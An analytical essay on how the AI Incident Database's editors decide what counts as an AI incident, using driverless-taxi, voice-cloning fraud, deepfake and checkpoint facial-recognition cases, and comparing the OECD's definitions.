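# How the AI Incident Database decides whether misuse and diffuse harms count as AI incidents

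## What the database records and how it tests a report

The AI Incident Database is a public online archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or something, or came close to doing so. Its early entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm behind a market "flash crash", and a facial recognition match that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, announced the launch in November 2020 in the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. He argued that developers repeat one another's mistakes because they have no central place to look them up. He modeled the database on aviation's shared archive of crashes and near misses, which has helped make flying safer, and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number that anyone can cite.

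The project was first hosted by the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by corporate and civil society representatives. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that exists to advance the database, now runs it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor. Anyone may submit a document, and the Collaborative encourages people to do so when in doubt. Human editors then decide what to do with it, and the page lists only two of them, Atherton and McGregor. Atherton is also the largest contributor, with 3,336 reports on the site's leaderboard against 417 for the next named person. The person who applies the rules most often therefore also finds much of the material, which is a good reason to examine the written rules closely.

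The database's size can be counted in reports or in incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident record is the editors' own short, numbered account of one event, and it can rest on many reports. Incident 3, on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, already had 18 reports in 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives a total of more than 1,000 reports, which belonged to fewer than 100 incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives more than 2,000 reports and more than 300 incidents, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives over 3,000 reports and over 750 incidents. By 14 May 2026 there were 6,173 reports, according to the title of McGregor's talk that day at NIST,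 the US standards agency. None of these numbers measures how often AI does harm, since they also depend on what the press covers and how much the editors have time to process.

### Why "incident"

The project began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its maintainers needed a word for the entries. McGregor (2026) explains the choice of "incident" in the NIST talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" are "not event-y", in McGregor's phrase, because they describe situations in which something might go wrong. "Catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" are too specific. The remaining candidate, "incident", covers things that happened, whether or not anyone intended them.

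This explanation came eight years after the fact, and the early texts are less clear. McGregor's founding paper has "failures" in its title and describes incidents as failures of intelligent systems in the real world, so a reader in 2020 could reasonably have thought the database was a catalogue of malfunctions. The argument about intent did appear in print before the talk, when Paeth and colleagues wrote that the rival term "AI accidents" nominally excludes purposeful harms. The current rules explicitly include malicious use.

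In aviation, an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. If the fire burns a crew member, the event is an accident. The AI Incident Database uses "incident" for both, so its list includes fatal air crashes as well as harmless near misses.

The definition of an AI incident took longer to settle than the name. The version of McGregor's paper posted in 2020 has no formal definition and only describes cases in which intelligent systems "have caused safety, fairness, or other real world problems". In the published version, McGregor (2021) added a definition requiring AI to have "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm", and pointed readers to longer online documentation written with Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their 2022 paper, McGregor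 and colleagues defined an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and credited Arnold with contributing to the first criteria and definition. The editors still use the 2022 wording, but by 2025 they had added "to people, property, or the environment" after the word "event".

Read literally, the 2021 wording required an editor to know that an AI system had caused harm or nearly caused it. The later wording requires only that a source allege the harm and that the system be implicated in it, which is a weaker link than causing it.

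The editors could not judge every submission by a one-sentence definition. On the website's page *Defining an "AI Incident"*, they contrast aviation, which has clear definitions, with AI, where computer scientists and philosophers still argue about what the term covers. So they adopted what they call adaptive criteria, a set of rules they add to as difficult cases arrive.

### The five questions

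Those rules are now in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). This second version of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, contains five questions for deciding whether a report describes an AI incident. An invented case illustrates the questions. A driverless taxi turns at a junction, hits a cyclist and breaks the cyclist's arm, and a local newspaper covers the collision.

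The editor first looks for a specific event, either a single occurrence or a traceable series of them. The taxi case passes because the article gives a day, a junction and an injured person. An opinion piece arguing that driverless taxis endanger cyclists would not pass. In a December 2022 blog post about their paper, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine learning system. This would not pass either, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Material of this kind can go into the database's second, more permissive category, the AI issue.

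The AI system must also be identifiable. Atherton and McGregor interpret this requirement broadly. They define AI as machine capabilities commonly associated with human intelligence, such as perception, prediction or language generation, and the system can include the sensors, human operators and office routines around a model. The editor does not need to know which model was involved, as long as the source establishes that some AI capability was in use. For the taxi, the article must make clear that software was driving. If the car had only a driver assistance feature, with a person responsible for supervising it, it would still involve an AI system, but the editor would file it under a different system class. A manufacturer's marketing label does not determine which class applies.

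The third question, whether the system is causally implicated, is the hardest to apply. A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events that led to the alleged harm, even if it was not the only cause or the main one. Editors use a but-for test, which asks whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. If so, the system is not implicated. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employee data because of ordinary faults in access control. The case falls outside the database because no AI component did anything to cause the leak, even though AI was the purpose of the programme.

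The wording gives an editor considerable discretion. "Probably" means nobody has to prove what would have happened otherwise. "Substantially the same way" means a harm can count even if a comparable harm might have happened by other means. The taxi case is easy to decide because the software made the turn that hit the cyclist.

The case is harder if a human driver runs into the back of the taxi while it is stopped at a red light. A taxi with a person at the wheel would have been stopped in the same place and probably hit in much the same way, so an editor applying the but-for test would have reason to leave the collision out. Yet Atherton and McGregor class "a specific collision involving an automated driving system" as an incident in their table of worked examples. The reasons they give are a bounded event, an identifiable system and concrete harm, and they don't mention the collision's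 cause. In their summary for driving cases, they likewise treat a collision as "ordinarily" an incident. An editor who followed the table alone could admit a crash that the but-for test would exclude.

The editor then asks whether there was harm or near harm. Harm covers injury, financial loss, psychological harm, damage to a reputation, interference with civil liberties, institutional or political harm, and damage to the environment. It must be "beyond ordinary inconvenience", but the threshold is low. A court filing that someone had to correct, an unjustified account suspension or short-lived damage to a reputation may be enough. The cyclist's broken arm clearly qualifies. A user's annoyance does not, and neither does a chatbot going offline for an afternoon, even if thousands of people complain, because the number of people affected does not turn an inconvenience into a harm. An outage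 that interrupted emergency care would qualify.

Near harm has a stricter meaning than the everyday "close call". It means that a chain of events could readily have caused harm, but something outside the AI system stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Similarly, the event can still be an incident if the cyclist swerves and escapes the taxi, but usually not if the taxi brakes in time by itself. Incident 8, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, is a recorded example, which Paeth and colleagues cite as behaviour that would have caused harm but for other factors in the environment.

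Under this rule, if two machines make the same dangerous movement, the database records the one that a bystander stops but not the one that stops itself. This is defensible for a collection meant to help people avoid repeated failures, because the second machine's safeguard worked. However, it also means that the database holds few examples of safeguards succeeding.

Editors consider the evidence last. At least one source must support the essential event, and the editor must be able to describe any uncertainty without making the record speculative. One good newspaper article is enough for the taxi collision. Editors prefer the main source to be a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing. Their next choice is an independent report with clear sourcing. If a regulator later investigates the collision, or the cyclist sues, editors add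 the resulting documents to the existing incident record because they concern the same event.

The taxi case passes all five. Not every submission will be so clear, and Atherton and McGregor call their rules defaults, which editors may set aside if following them to the letter would make a record less accurate, harder to read or unfair to the evidence. Editors should keep any exception narrow and leave a brief note where it affects, for example, the boundary of a record or the attribution of an event.

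### Allegations and findings

The guide's opening principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. A report can therefore pass the test without the editors having found its allegation to be true. "Alleged" means that a source makes the claim. Calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

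This principle is in some tension with the but-for test, which requires a judgement about cause. The two are compatible if the editor judges the claim as the source makes it, asking whether the software played an important part in the collision if the newspaper has the facts right. Editors seem to do roughly this in practice. McGregor and colleagues wrote in 2022 that in most cases the decision depends on whether someone is alleging that the event meets the stricter criteria for an incident. What the database records as an incident therefore depends a good deal on who makes allegations and who gets them published.

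The project has been reluctant to rule on the facts since it began. The Partnership on AI's members often held opposed views, and McGregor explained in the 2020 paper that the database would bring those views together and avoid a narrative of its own. Incidents had no titles then, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them. They now have titles, which editors word cautiously, as they do the rest of the record. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts rest on a source's claim or a pending lawsuit. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they can state the finding directly. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the underlying wrongdoing as "alleged".

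The editors also have little means of checking what they receive. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases lack the investigators that aviation has and rely on public material, mainly trade and news media. Critics cited in the paper object that such coverage gives developers too little information to avoid the same mistake. A newspaper can report that a taxi hit a cyclist without knowing what the car's sensors registered, and the incident record will also lack that information unless a regulator or the company publishes it.

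Later reporting can also cast doubt on an existing record. If a forensic report turns out to be forged, or experts dispute that a video was AI-generated, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause or to revise the entry to reflect the doubt. Editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection if the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement.

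## Deepfakes and fraud as cases of deliberate misuse

Many of the cases now reaching the database involve people who meant to do harm, unlike the accidental driverless taxi injury in the previous section. These people usually use deepfakes, which are synthetic images, videos or voice recordings that imitate real people. Editors judge these cases by the same five questions, none of which concerns intent. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include documented harm "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced".

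Misuse, failure and security serve only as categories for analysing a record. Misuse means that someone intentionally used AI to cause or facilitate harm. In a failure, the system does something harmful that its task did not call for, as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent that a lawyer then files in court. In a security case, an attacker exploits a weakness in an AI system, for example by tricking a support chatbot into handing over someone's account. The categories can overlap. Incident 1296, listed in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), is both misuse and a security case, because an attacker in Denmark reportedly got past an AI system's safety filters to obtain guidance for a hammer assault.

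A deepfake scam counts as an AI incident even if the generator worked perfectly. A voice-cloning tool, for example, is built to produce convincing imitations, and the harm comes from how a scammer uses them.

### A voice-cloning fraud under the rules

The AI Incident Database records a fraud in Italy that illustrates deliberate misuse. In February 2025, scammers allegedly cloned the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and phoned leading business people. They reportedly claimed to need money to free kidnapped journalists. One businessman allegedly sent nearly €1 million to accounts in the Netherlands and Hong Kong before he realised it was a fraud. Police reportedly froze the funds.

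The several calls count as a specific event because Atherton and McGregor let editors treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. The AI system is identifiable as voice cloning even if the product is unknown, in which case editors should leave the developer unnamed rather than guess based on which tools are popular.

The cloned voice contributed to the harm because it helped persuade people that they were talking to the minister. The scammers also relied on spoofed government phone numbers and an international money-laundering network, but an implicated AI system doesn't have to be the only cause. The financial loss counts as harm rather than near harm because the police acted after the money was transferred. The record marks the remaining uncertainty with "allegedly" and "reportedly".

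The scam might still have counted as an incident if the businessman had not paid. Atherton and McGregor write that a scam may become an incident when someone uses deceptive AI-generated material against a target, "not only when money changes hands". In their example, a bank employee intervenes when a victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money. This is near harm if a source documents both the scam and the intervention. If the voice-cloning service's own safeguard had stopped the fraud by blocking the request to imitate a minister, there would usually be no incident.

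A bank's automatic payment filter falls between these examples. It is a built-in safeguard, but it is independent of the voice-cloning system, so a payment it blocks seems to count as a near harm under the rule's wording.

The rules are less clear about a target who hangs up. The scammers have used the fake voice against a real person, but the editor still needs harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor advise that a failed cyberattack can qualify if a real target entered a chain of events in which harm was credible, but that editors shouldn't count every blocked probe. By the same reasoning, a scam call would probably qualify if a businessman prepared the transfer and then rang the ministry to check, but probably not if he recognised the trick in the first ten seconds.

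### Demonstrations, satire and political images

Making a deepfake is not enough to create an incident. If researchers generate a deceptive image to show that they can, the result is usually an AI issue. The same image could become an incident if someone used it to defraud investors or blackmail the person shown.

Editors exclude clearly labelled satire unless there is evidence that it deceived or harmed someone. Similarly, a political meme, attack image or campaign advertisement doesn't qualify merely because it is misleading or offensive. Editors look for a particular use of the material and a documented adverse consequence, which can be for an institution or for the public's ability to know what is true. In one example that Atherton and McGregor count as an incident, people circulate a false AI-generated video of a candidate and it prompts an official complaint.

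The standard appears to have tightened during 2026. In February, Atherton explained that the database does not generally catalogue political satire but does record synthetic media that blurs the line between real and manipulated evidence "in ways that plausibly erode public trust". Atherton's example was Incident 1357, in which the White House reportedly shared a purportedly AI-altered arrest photo showing a protester crying. By October, the guide required a documented consequence rather than just a plausible one.

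Editors would need to review some earlier records again under that rule. Incident 1302 concerns a viral image that purportedly showed Donald Trump using a walker, and Incident 1340 concerns an image of JD Vance and Usha Vance in a public altercation. Both titles describe the image's circulation but no effect, so an editor applying the October wording would have to find an effect in the attached reports.

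In some cases, the harm is well documented but the use of AI is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Malicious actors* page lists Incident 543, from May 2023, in which an account allegedly impersonating Bloomberg posted a false image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image reportedly caused a brief dip in the market. Analysts reportedly described it as "likely" AI-generated, so the record's title calls it "purported". Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state AI generation as fact. They also ask editors to check that a source does more than suspect AI or call an image digitally altered. If the Pentagon image turned out to have been made with ordinary editing software, the database would have no reason to keep the record, even though the harm would be the same.

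### Could someone have made the fake without AI?

This possibility creates a problem for the but-for test even when nobody disputes the AI's involvement. If AI did alter the arrest photo, one editor could reason that there would have been no false picture without the AI's output, so the system is implicated. Another editor could reason that a staff member might have made the same change by hand, since people retouched photographs long before AI image tools existed. The harm would then have happened in substantially the same way, and the system would not be implicated.

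Atherton and McGregor don't say which comparison to make. Their wording favours the first, because the test concerns what would *probably* have happened. Someone could have retouched the photo by hand, but that doesn't make it likely that they would have. An editor who excluded every fake that a skilled person could have produced without AI would exclude a large part of the deepfake collection, which is not how the database works.

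The answer is less convincing when the criminals are experienced. Incident 1275 involves a purportedly AI-enhanced phishing campaign that impersonated Australian government services. Phishing is older than generative AI, and the people behind this campaign might well have sent fraudulent messages without it. The case for inclusion would be stronger if a source showed what AI had added, such as more persuasive messages or many more of them. The Italian fraud is easier to justify including because, without voice cloning, the scammers would have needed a person who could imitate the minister convincingly over the phone.

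### How the mix of cases has changed

Annotators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified 100 incidents from the early database, with two people independently reviewing each one. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, they labelled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as "deliberate or expected".

Recent figures are very different. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to read the database's reports and label the incidents. An earlier version of its results classed 51% of incidents as intentionally caused. It put 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, in a category for malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page,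 and the initiative still finds that about half were intentional.

These numbers don't show a rise from 4% to about 50%, because the CSET label depends on whether anyone responsible for the system would have expected it to behave roughly as it did, not on malice. Starbucks, for example, used scheduling software that gave its workers unpredictable shifts and incomes. If the software did what the company expected, this would be "deliberate or expected" under the CSET definition, even though nobody set out to hurt the staff. But if strangers trick a company's chatbot into abusing people, the company's system has behaved unexpectedly, and the case could count as an accident.

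Under the MIT definition, harm is intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the label doesn't measure human malice. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has machine-assigned labels for 988 incidents, of which 416 are intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other. But the classifier labelled the main cause as human in only 281 incidents and as "other" in 8, so at least 127 incidents must be labelled both intentional and mainly caused by AI. The 283 incidents classified under malicious actors are a better starting point for counting people who misuse AI.

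How well a language model can make these judgements is also somewhat uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on a common answer. All eight models tested matched that answer on questions of cause, including intent, more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. This is encouraging, but ten incidents is a very small sample.

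A human classification of more recent data gives a rather different picture. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, divided the ways in which AI causes harm into six mechanisms. Three are deliberate:

- **Harm by design:** the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user turns a system to harmful ends against its developer's intentions. In 2023, for instance, users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice software to make celebrities appear to say hateful things.
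- **Attacks:** someone compromises the AI system itself, often to get around its safeguards.

The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of where someone deployed it. Hoffmann classifies the Starbucks case as integration harm.

Hoffmann then applied the scheme to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure played a part in 89 of them, and most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT finding, drawn from the same database, that about half were intentional. One reason for the difference may be that Hoffmann treated borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

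In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. The Italian fraud shows why, since it was misuse in Hoffmann's sense if the scammers used a commercial voice tool in breach of its rules, but harm by design if they used software built for fraud, and outsiders rarely know which was used. This difficulty does not arise under the editors' guide, because its definition of misuse covers both.

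The best evidence of a real shift in the collection comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which applies one method to every year. On its timeline page, it reports that the share of intentional incidents rose each year from 2021 to 2025. Systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected cases by subject rather than intent. Starting from the same kind of machine classification, it found 296 deepfake incidents with 1,114 reports between March 2017 and September 2025. That was roughly a quarter of the database, which held about 1,200 incidents at the time. Monthly numbers stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023.

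These counts don't show how risky deepfake tools are. More incidents might mean that each use does more harm, that more people use the tools, or that journalists have become more interested. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate these effects by adjusting for Google searches and for the popularity of eight deepfake projects on the software site GitHub. After the adjustment, the upward shift began in March 2022, before the surge in raw numbers, and lasted for the remaining 43 months. GitHub popularity is a weak proxy for how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues treat the result as a pattern in reporting and don't claim to measure the risk per use.

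Their test on self-driving cars gives good reason for this caution. California requires companies to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the database with a much fuller record, of a kind that doesn't exist for deepfakes. Over 85 months, the two series were only weakly correlated (0.123).

How editors group events also affects the totals. Incident 1256, about purported deepfake investment advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor, counts as one incident. So does Incident 1306, about a Florida couple who reportedly lost $45,000 to an Elon Musk impersonation. Atherton's roundup lists four more records of Musk-themed scams from the same three-month batch.

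The roundup shows how easily readers can mistake the records for a measurement. Atherton wrote in it that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian, citing a "study", reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, cite this as evidence that the public wants such statements and that there is a responsibility to get them right. McGregor was less guarded in June, when he listed the Guardian's use of the analysis among the database's achievements.

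### Should misuse have its own category?

One objection to grouping all these cases together is that much of the vocabulary for AI incidents, such as the rejected name "AI accidents", implies that something went wrong. The CSET classification has a field for causes within the AI system, and its options are that the system didn't do what its designer or operator intended, that it couldn't handle its surroundings or inputs, or that nobody could properly monitor or control it. A successful voice-cloning fraud need not involve any of these. The database's Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy has the same problem, because it covers a system's purpose, the techniques behind it and the technical causes of its failure, and a scam may involve no technical failure.

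The remedies differ as well. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving operations and regulators investigated. Abraham and colleagues point out that these responses were possible because a few identifiable companies ran the cars. Anonymous users have copied deepfake software thousands of times, and no regulator can recall it. Researchers trying to prevent harm therefore have good reason to study the two groups separately.

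In the May 2026 talk at NIST, McGregor argued that people can misuse AI to do anything and that misuse is "approaching an infinity". McGregor ended the talk by asking people to be specific about types and write "AI security incident" or "AI misuse incident" when that is what they mean.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advised governments to begin with security incidents and label the data as such. The reasons are largely political. A record of harm can help someone sue the company responsible, so powerful firms have a motive to resist governments collecting such records. Governments already share data on software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that this benefits both companies and the public. McGregor also welcomed H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that would define terms including misuse and security incidents,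 and create a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary steps.

Starting incident collection with security would miss some deepfakes. In the NIST talk, McGregor proposed treating misuse as a security incident when a hosted model fulfils a request it is supposed to refuse. A government's security collection would then include a scam call made by tricking an online voice service into cloning a minister's voice, but not the same call made with an unrestricted model on the scammer's home computer. The victim loses the same amount either way, and the police may never learn which tool the scammer used.

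Editors can answer these objections by admitting a case first and labelling its type afterwards. The database already works this way, since its taxonomies apply to incidents that editors have accepted. This seems better for an archive that depends on news reports, because intent is often unknown when a case arrives. The CSET annotators still could not determine it for 24 of their 100 incidents. This order also lets types overlap, so nobody has to decide whether the Danish assault belongs under misuse or security. It is compatible with McGregor's request for more specific names.

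Labels don't reduce the editors' workload, though. Atherton's roundup covers 108 incidents added in three months, and the largest group was impersonation for profit. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a new record for every post, transaction or target in a campaign. That helps when a single operation produces thousands of fakes, but not when thousands of scammers work separately. If the number of scammers keeps growing, the editors will have to leave out scams that meet all five criteria, and researchers who filter the database by type won't be able to tell how many are missing.

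## Facial recognition at checkpoints and the split between incidents and issues

A surveillance camera can affect everyone who walks past it without producing the victim, date and sum of money that a deepfake scam usually has, so editors find it harder to say what happened and to whom. In their 2022 paper, McGregor and colleagues wrote that the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not accepted them as incidents and were waiting for a known case in which the software misidentified a Palestinian.

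### When does the harm begin?

Under the editors' approach at the time, the harm begins with an error. If the software matches a traveller to the wrong person and soldiers detain him, there is a date, a place, a faulty output and someone who suffered from it. The editors could then create an incident and attach all the waiting reports without having to decide whether the surveillance itself was wrong.

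McGregor and colleagues also considered treating the system's existence as an interference with Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. On this view, software that recognised every face correctly would still do harm, and perhaps more of it, because it would track people more reliably.

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* gives this view some support. It describes a checkpoint in Hebron with at least 24 cameras outside, which Palestinians have to pass to reach work, schools and healthcare. No other racial group living in that part of the city has to use such checkpoints, and the databases behind the software hold only Palestinians' data. Amnesty International considers facial recognition "incompatible with human rights" when used for surveillance.

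McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that the but-for test makes this case difficult. Palestinians might themselves argue that a checkpoint's human operators would impose the same harms without the cameras, in which case the system would not be implicated.

The decision depends largely on which harm the editor considers. Without software, soldiers could still stop and question people, and the rule about who must use the checkpoint would still exist. But they could hardly build a searchable collection of thousands of faces or recognise strangers from it in seconds. The current test is about "this specific harm", which favours inclusion if the allegation concerns collecting and matching faces, and exclusion if it concerns ordinary checkpoint delays.

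### A second category

Editors used to have to either create a full incident record or reject the submission, and a backlog had built up in the review queue. The 2022 paper's remedy was the AI issue, a category for alleged harms that have "yet to occur or be detected".

The distinction between incidents and issues comes from computer security, which separates vulnerabilities from exposures. In the paper's example, a flaw in web server software is a vulnerability, and an exposure occurs when a server reveals private data. An exposure may motivate other people to fix the flaw, but they shouldn't need to wait for one. Likewise, an issue is a warning that an incident is likely unless the people deploying AI systems act.

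The definition of an issue now reads "harm or near harm" in both Paeth and colleagues' paper and the current guide, which matches the definition of an incident, where near harm was already included. The words "or be detected" matter more for the checkpoints, because the software might already have misidentified someone without anybody outside the military knowing.

McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of issues in their December 2022 post. The first was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could reportedly press charges with 97% accuracy. They called the harm "inevitable" but left the story out of the incident collection because the harm had not happened yet. The second, an article about the risks of deepfakes in online relationships, did not count as an incident because it gave no specific example. The third, the street sign research mentioned earlier, described a weakness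 that no one had yet exploited.

The checkpoint reports don't fit well with these examples because soldiers were already scanning real people. They most resemble the article on online relationships, where harm may well have occurred but the editors had no particular victim to record.

McGregor and colleagues also argued that a lower tier would be useful under future regulation. In US aviation, accidents always require a report, while reporting a less serious incident is voluntary unless an authority demands it. If governments begin to penalise companies for hiding AI incidents, a lower tier would let a company disclose a problem first and settle the classification later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties.

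This could bring in reports of problems that companies would otherwise keep quiet about while their lawyers argued over definitions. It could also give a company a convenient category for a harm it already knows about. The argument is weak for military surveillance, because an army has no comparable reason to report itself.

### How the database lists the reports now

The AI Incident Database now lists reports of this kind as an incident. *Incident 368* concerns Blue Wolf, a smartphone app that Israeli soldiers use to photograph Palestinians in the West Bank and match their faces to a database. The record has ten reports, one from 2019 and nine from 2021. The 2019 report, by the US broadcaster NPR, describes checkpoints where Palestinians place an electronic ID card on a sensor, look into a camera and walk through. The 2022 paper probably refers to these reports, although it doesn't identify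 them.

If so, the editors changed their minds quickly. *AI Incident Roundup – October '22* (Schwartz and Lam, 2022), published on 14 November 2022, listed Incident 368 among the month's new records. The paper describing the reports as still waiting appeared online four days later, but its latest web citation dates from late September, so the text was probably out of date before publication. Khoa Lam co-wrote both documents and is the named editor of the Incident 368 record.

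The description of Incident 368 mentions no misidentification. It originally called the programme "controversial" and said the Israeli military had deployed it to monitor Palestinians. The newer wording on the AI Incident Database's *Blue Wolf* page omits "controversial" and adds "reportedly". The harmed parties now include Palestinians living in the West Bank, "Privacy" and "Biometric data subjects", meaning people whose physical features the system records. In this record, at least, the editors have treated surveillance as a harm without requiring a mistake.

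Atherton and McGregor don't discuss this case, so we can only infer whether the record meets the current guide. They list privacy as an interest that an incident can harm, but editors use that label to describe incidents they have already accepted. It doesn't make every use of a camera an incident. For surveillance claims, the guide tells editors to check whether the source describes "a bounded deployment and traceable transactions or decisions".

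The deployment looks bounded, since the reports describe one army using a named app in one territory. There is also some evidence that the app affects soldiers' decisions. The Palestine Chronicle's *‘Blue Wolf’* (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that soldiers detain people when the app sends an alert. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the app flashes different colours to indicate whether soldiers should arrest someone, detain them or leave them alone.

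The Palestine Chronicle doesn't name anyone whom soldiers detained in this way. Its article falls short if "traceable" means that an editor must be able to point to a particular detention, but qualifies if it is enough to show how the app's output leads to a detention. The second reading fits the rest of the guide better, because Atherton and McGregor accept a consequential decision about an identifiable "cohort" as an incident when they discuss algorithms in government. On that reading, the Blue Wolf reports probably count as incidents. NPR's story would be a weaker basis for a record by itself. NPR says in the headline that face recognition speeds up crossings but "raises concerns", and an editor with no other source could reasonably file the story as an issue.

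The date is less satisfactory, because a bounded deployment should have a clearer beginning. The editors dated Incident 368 to 1 June 2016, but the Palestine Chronicle puts the start of Blue Wolf around 2019.

### Repeated misidentifications as variants

The AI Incident Database later added an alleged misidentification of the kind its editors had been waiting for, but from Gaza. *Incident 659* covers a facial recognition programme that Israeli military intelligence reportedly introduced there after the attacks of 7 October 2023. On 19 November, soldiers at a checkpoint detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha, allegedly because of a false match. The record lists Abu Toha and privacy among the harmed parties.

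The rules don't require the software to be the only cause, and here it wasn't. An intelligence officer quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database said the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad.

A programme that scans crowds could produce many such errors. McGregor and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, using the West Bank checkpoints as their example. If every misidentification became public and received its own incident record, the editors would soon be unable to keep up. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed recording the first as an incident and later ones as variants of it, because the system, causes and harms would be the same.

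Each variant would have its own number so that people could cite it. If the original incident were AIID:5000, a variant could be AIID:5000.1. The prefix identifies the organisation that issued the number, which would allow several countries' databases to share records. A variant also doesn't need to have appeared anywhere outside the database. This matters at checkpoints because most people's detention, unlike a well-known poet's, would not make the news.

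The editors link Incident 659 to Incident 368 as a similar incident, not as a variant. The rules support this choice because the two events involve different systems. The Gaza programme reportedly uses technology from Corsight and Google Photos, whereas the Blue Wolf record lists AnyVision as the developer.

Another false match by the Gaza programme would be a natural variant of Incident 659. However, Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident if grouping events would obscure distinct people, places, official responses or historical significance. They also allow separate records for a whole operation and for one event within it. Abu Toha's detention has its own date, place and victim, so it could have a separate record under this rule, but the editors have described it within the record for the whole programme.

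This saves work, but it makes the database a poor guide to how many people such a system has harmed, because one incident could represent a single wrongful detention or hundreds.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes incidents from risks differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm. These definitions are not wholly independent of the database's own, since Kevin Paeth did early research and drafting for the OECD and McGregor gave feedback.

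Surveillance fits the OECD definition more easily. A "circumstance" can be a continuing state of affairs, and harmful use counts even if the system doesn't malfunction. The listed harms include human rights violations. The definition also covers systems that aren't yet widely deployed, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

The OECD's public monitor of AI news includes *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022), which describes soldiers who had to upload data and photographs of at least 50 Palestinians per shift, including children and elderly people. The monitor classes this as an incident because it violated privacy and human rights, and does not mention a false match. It also classes the Gaza programme as an incident in *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to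 Civilian Detentions* (2024), for reasons that include wrongful detentions.

These labels have limited authority. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models assign them, and the site carries a warning not to present its contents as the organisation's official views. The labels show that the definition can cover surveillance even when the system makes no error, but not that the member countries would agree in this case.

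The two schemes also differ on close calls, such as when a bank employee stops a victim of voice cloning from transferring money. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident.

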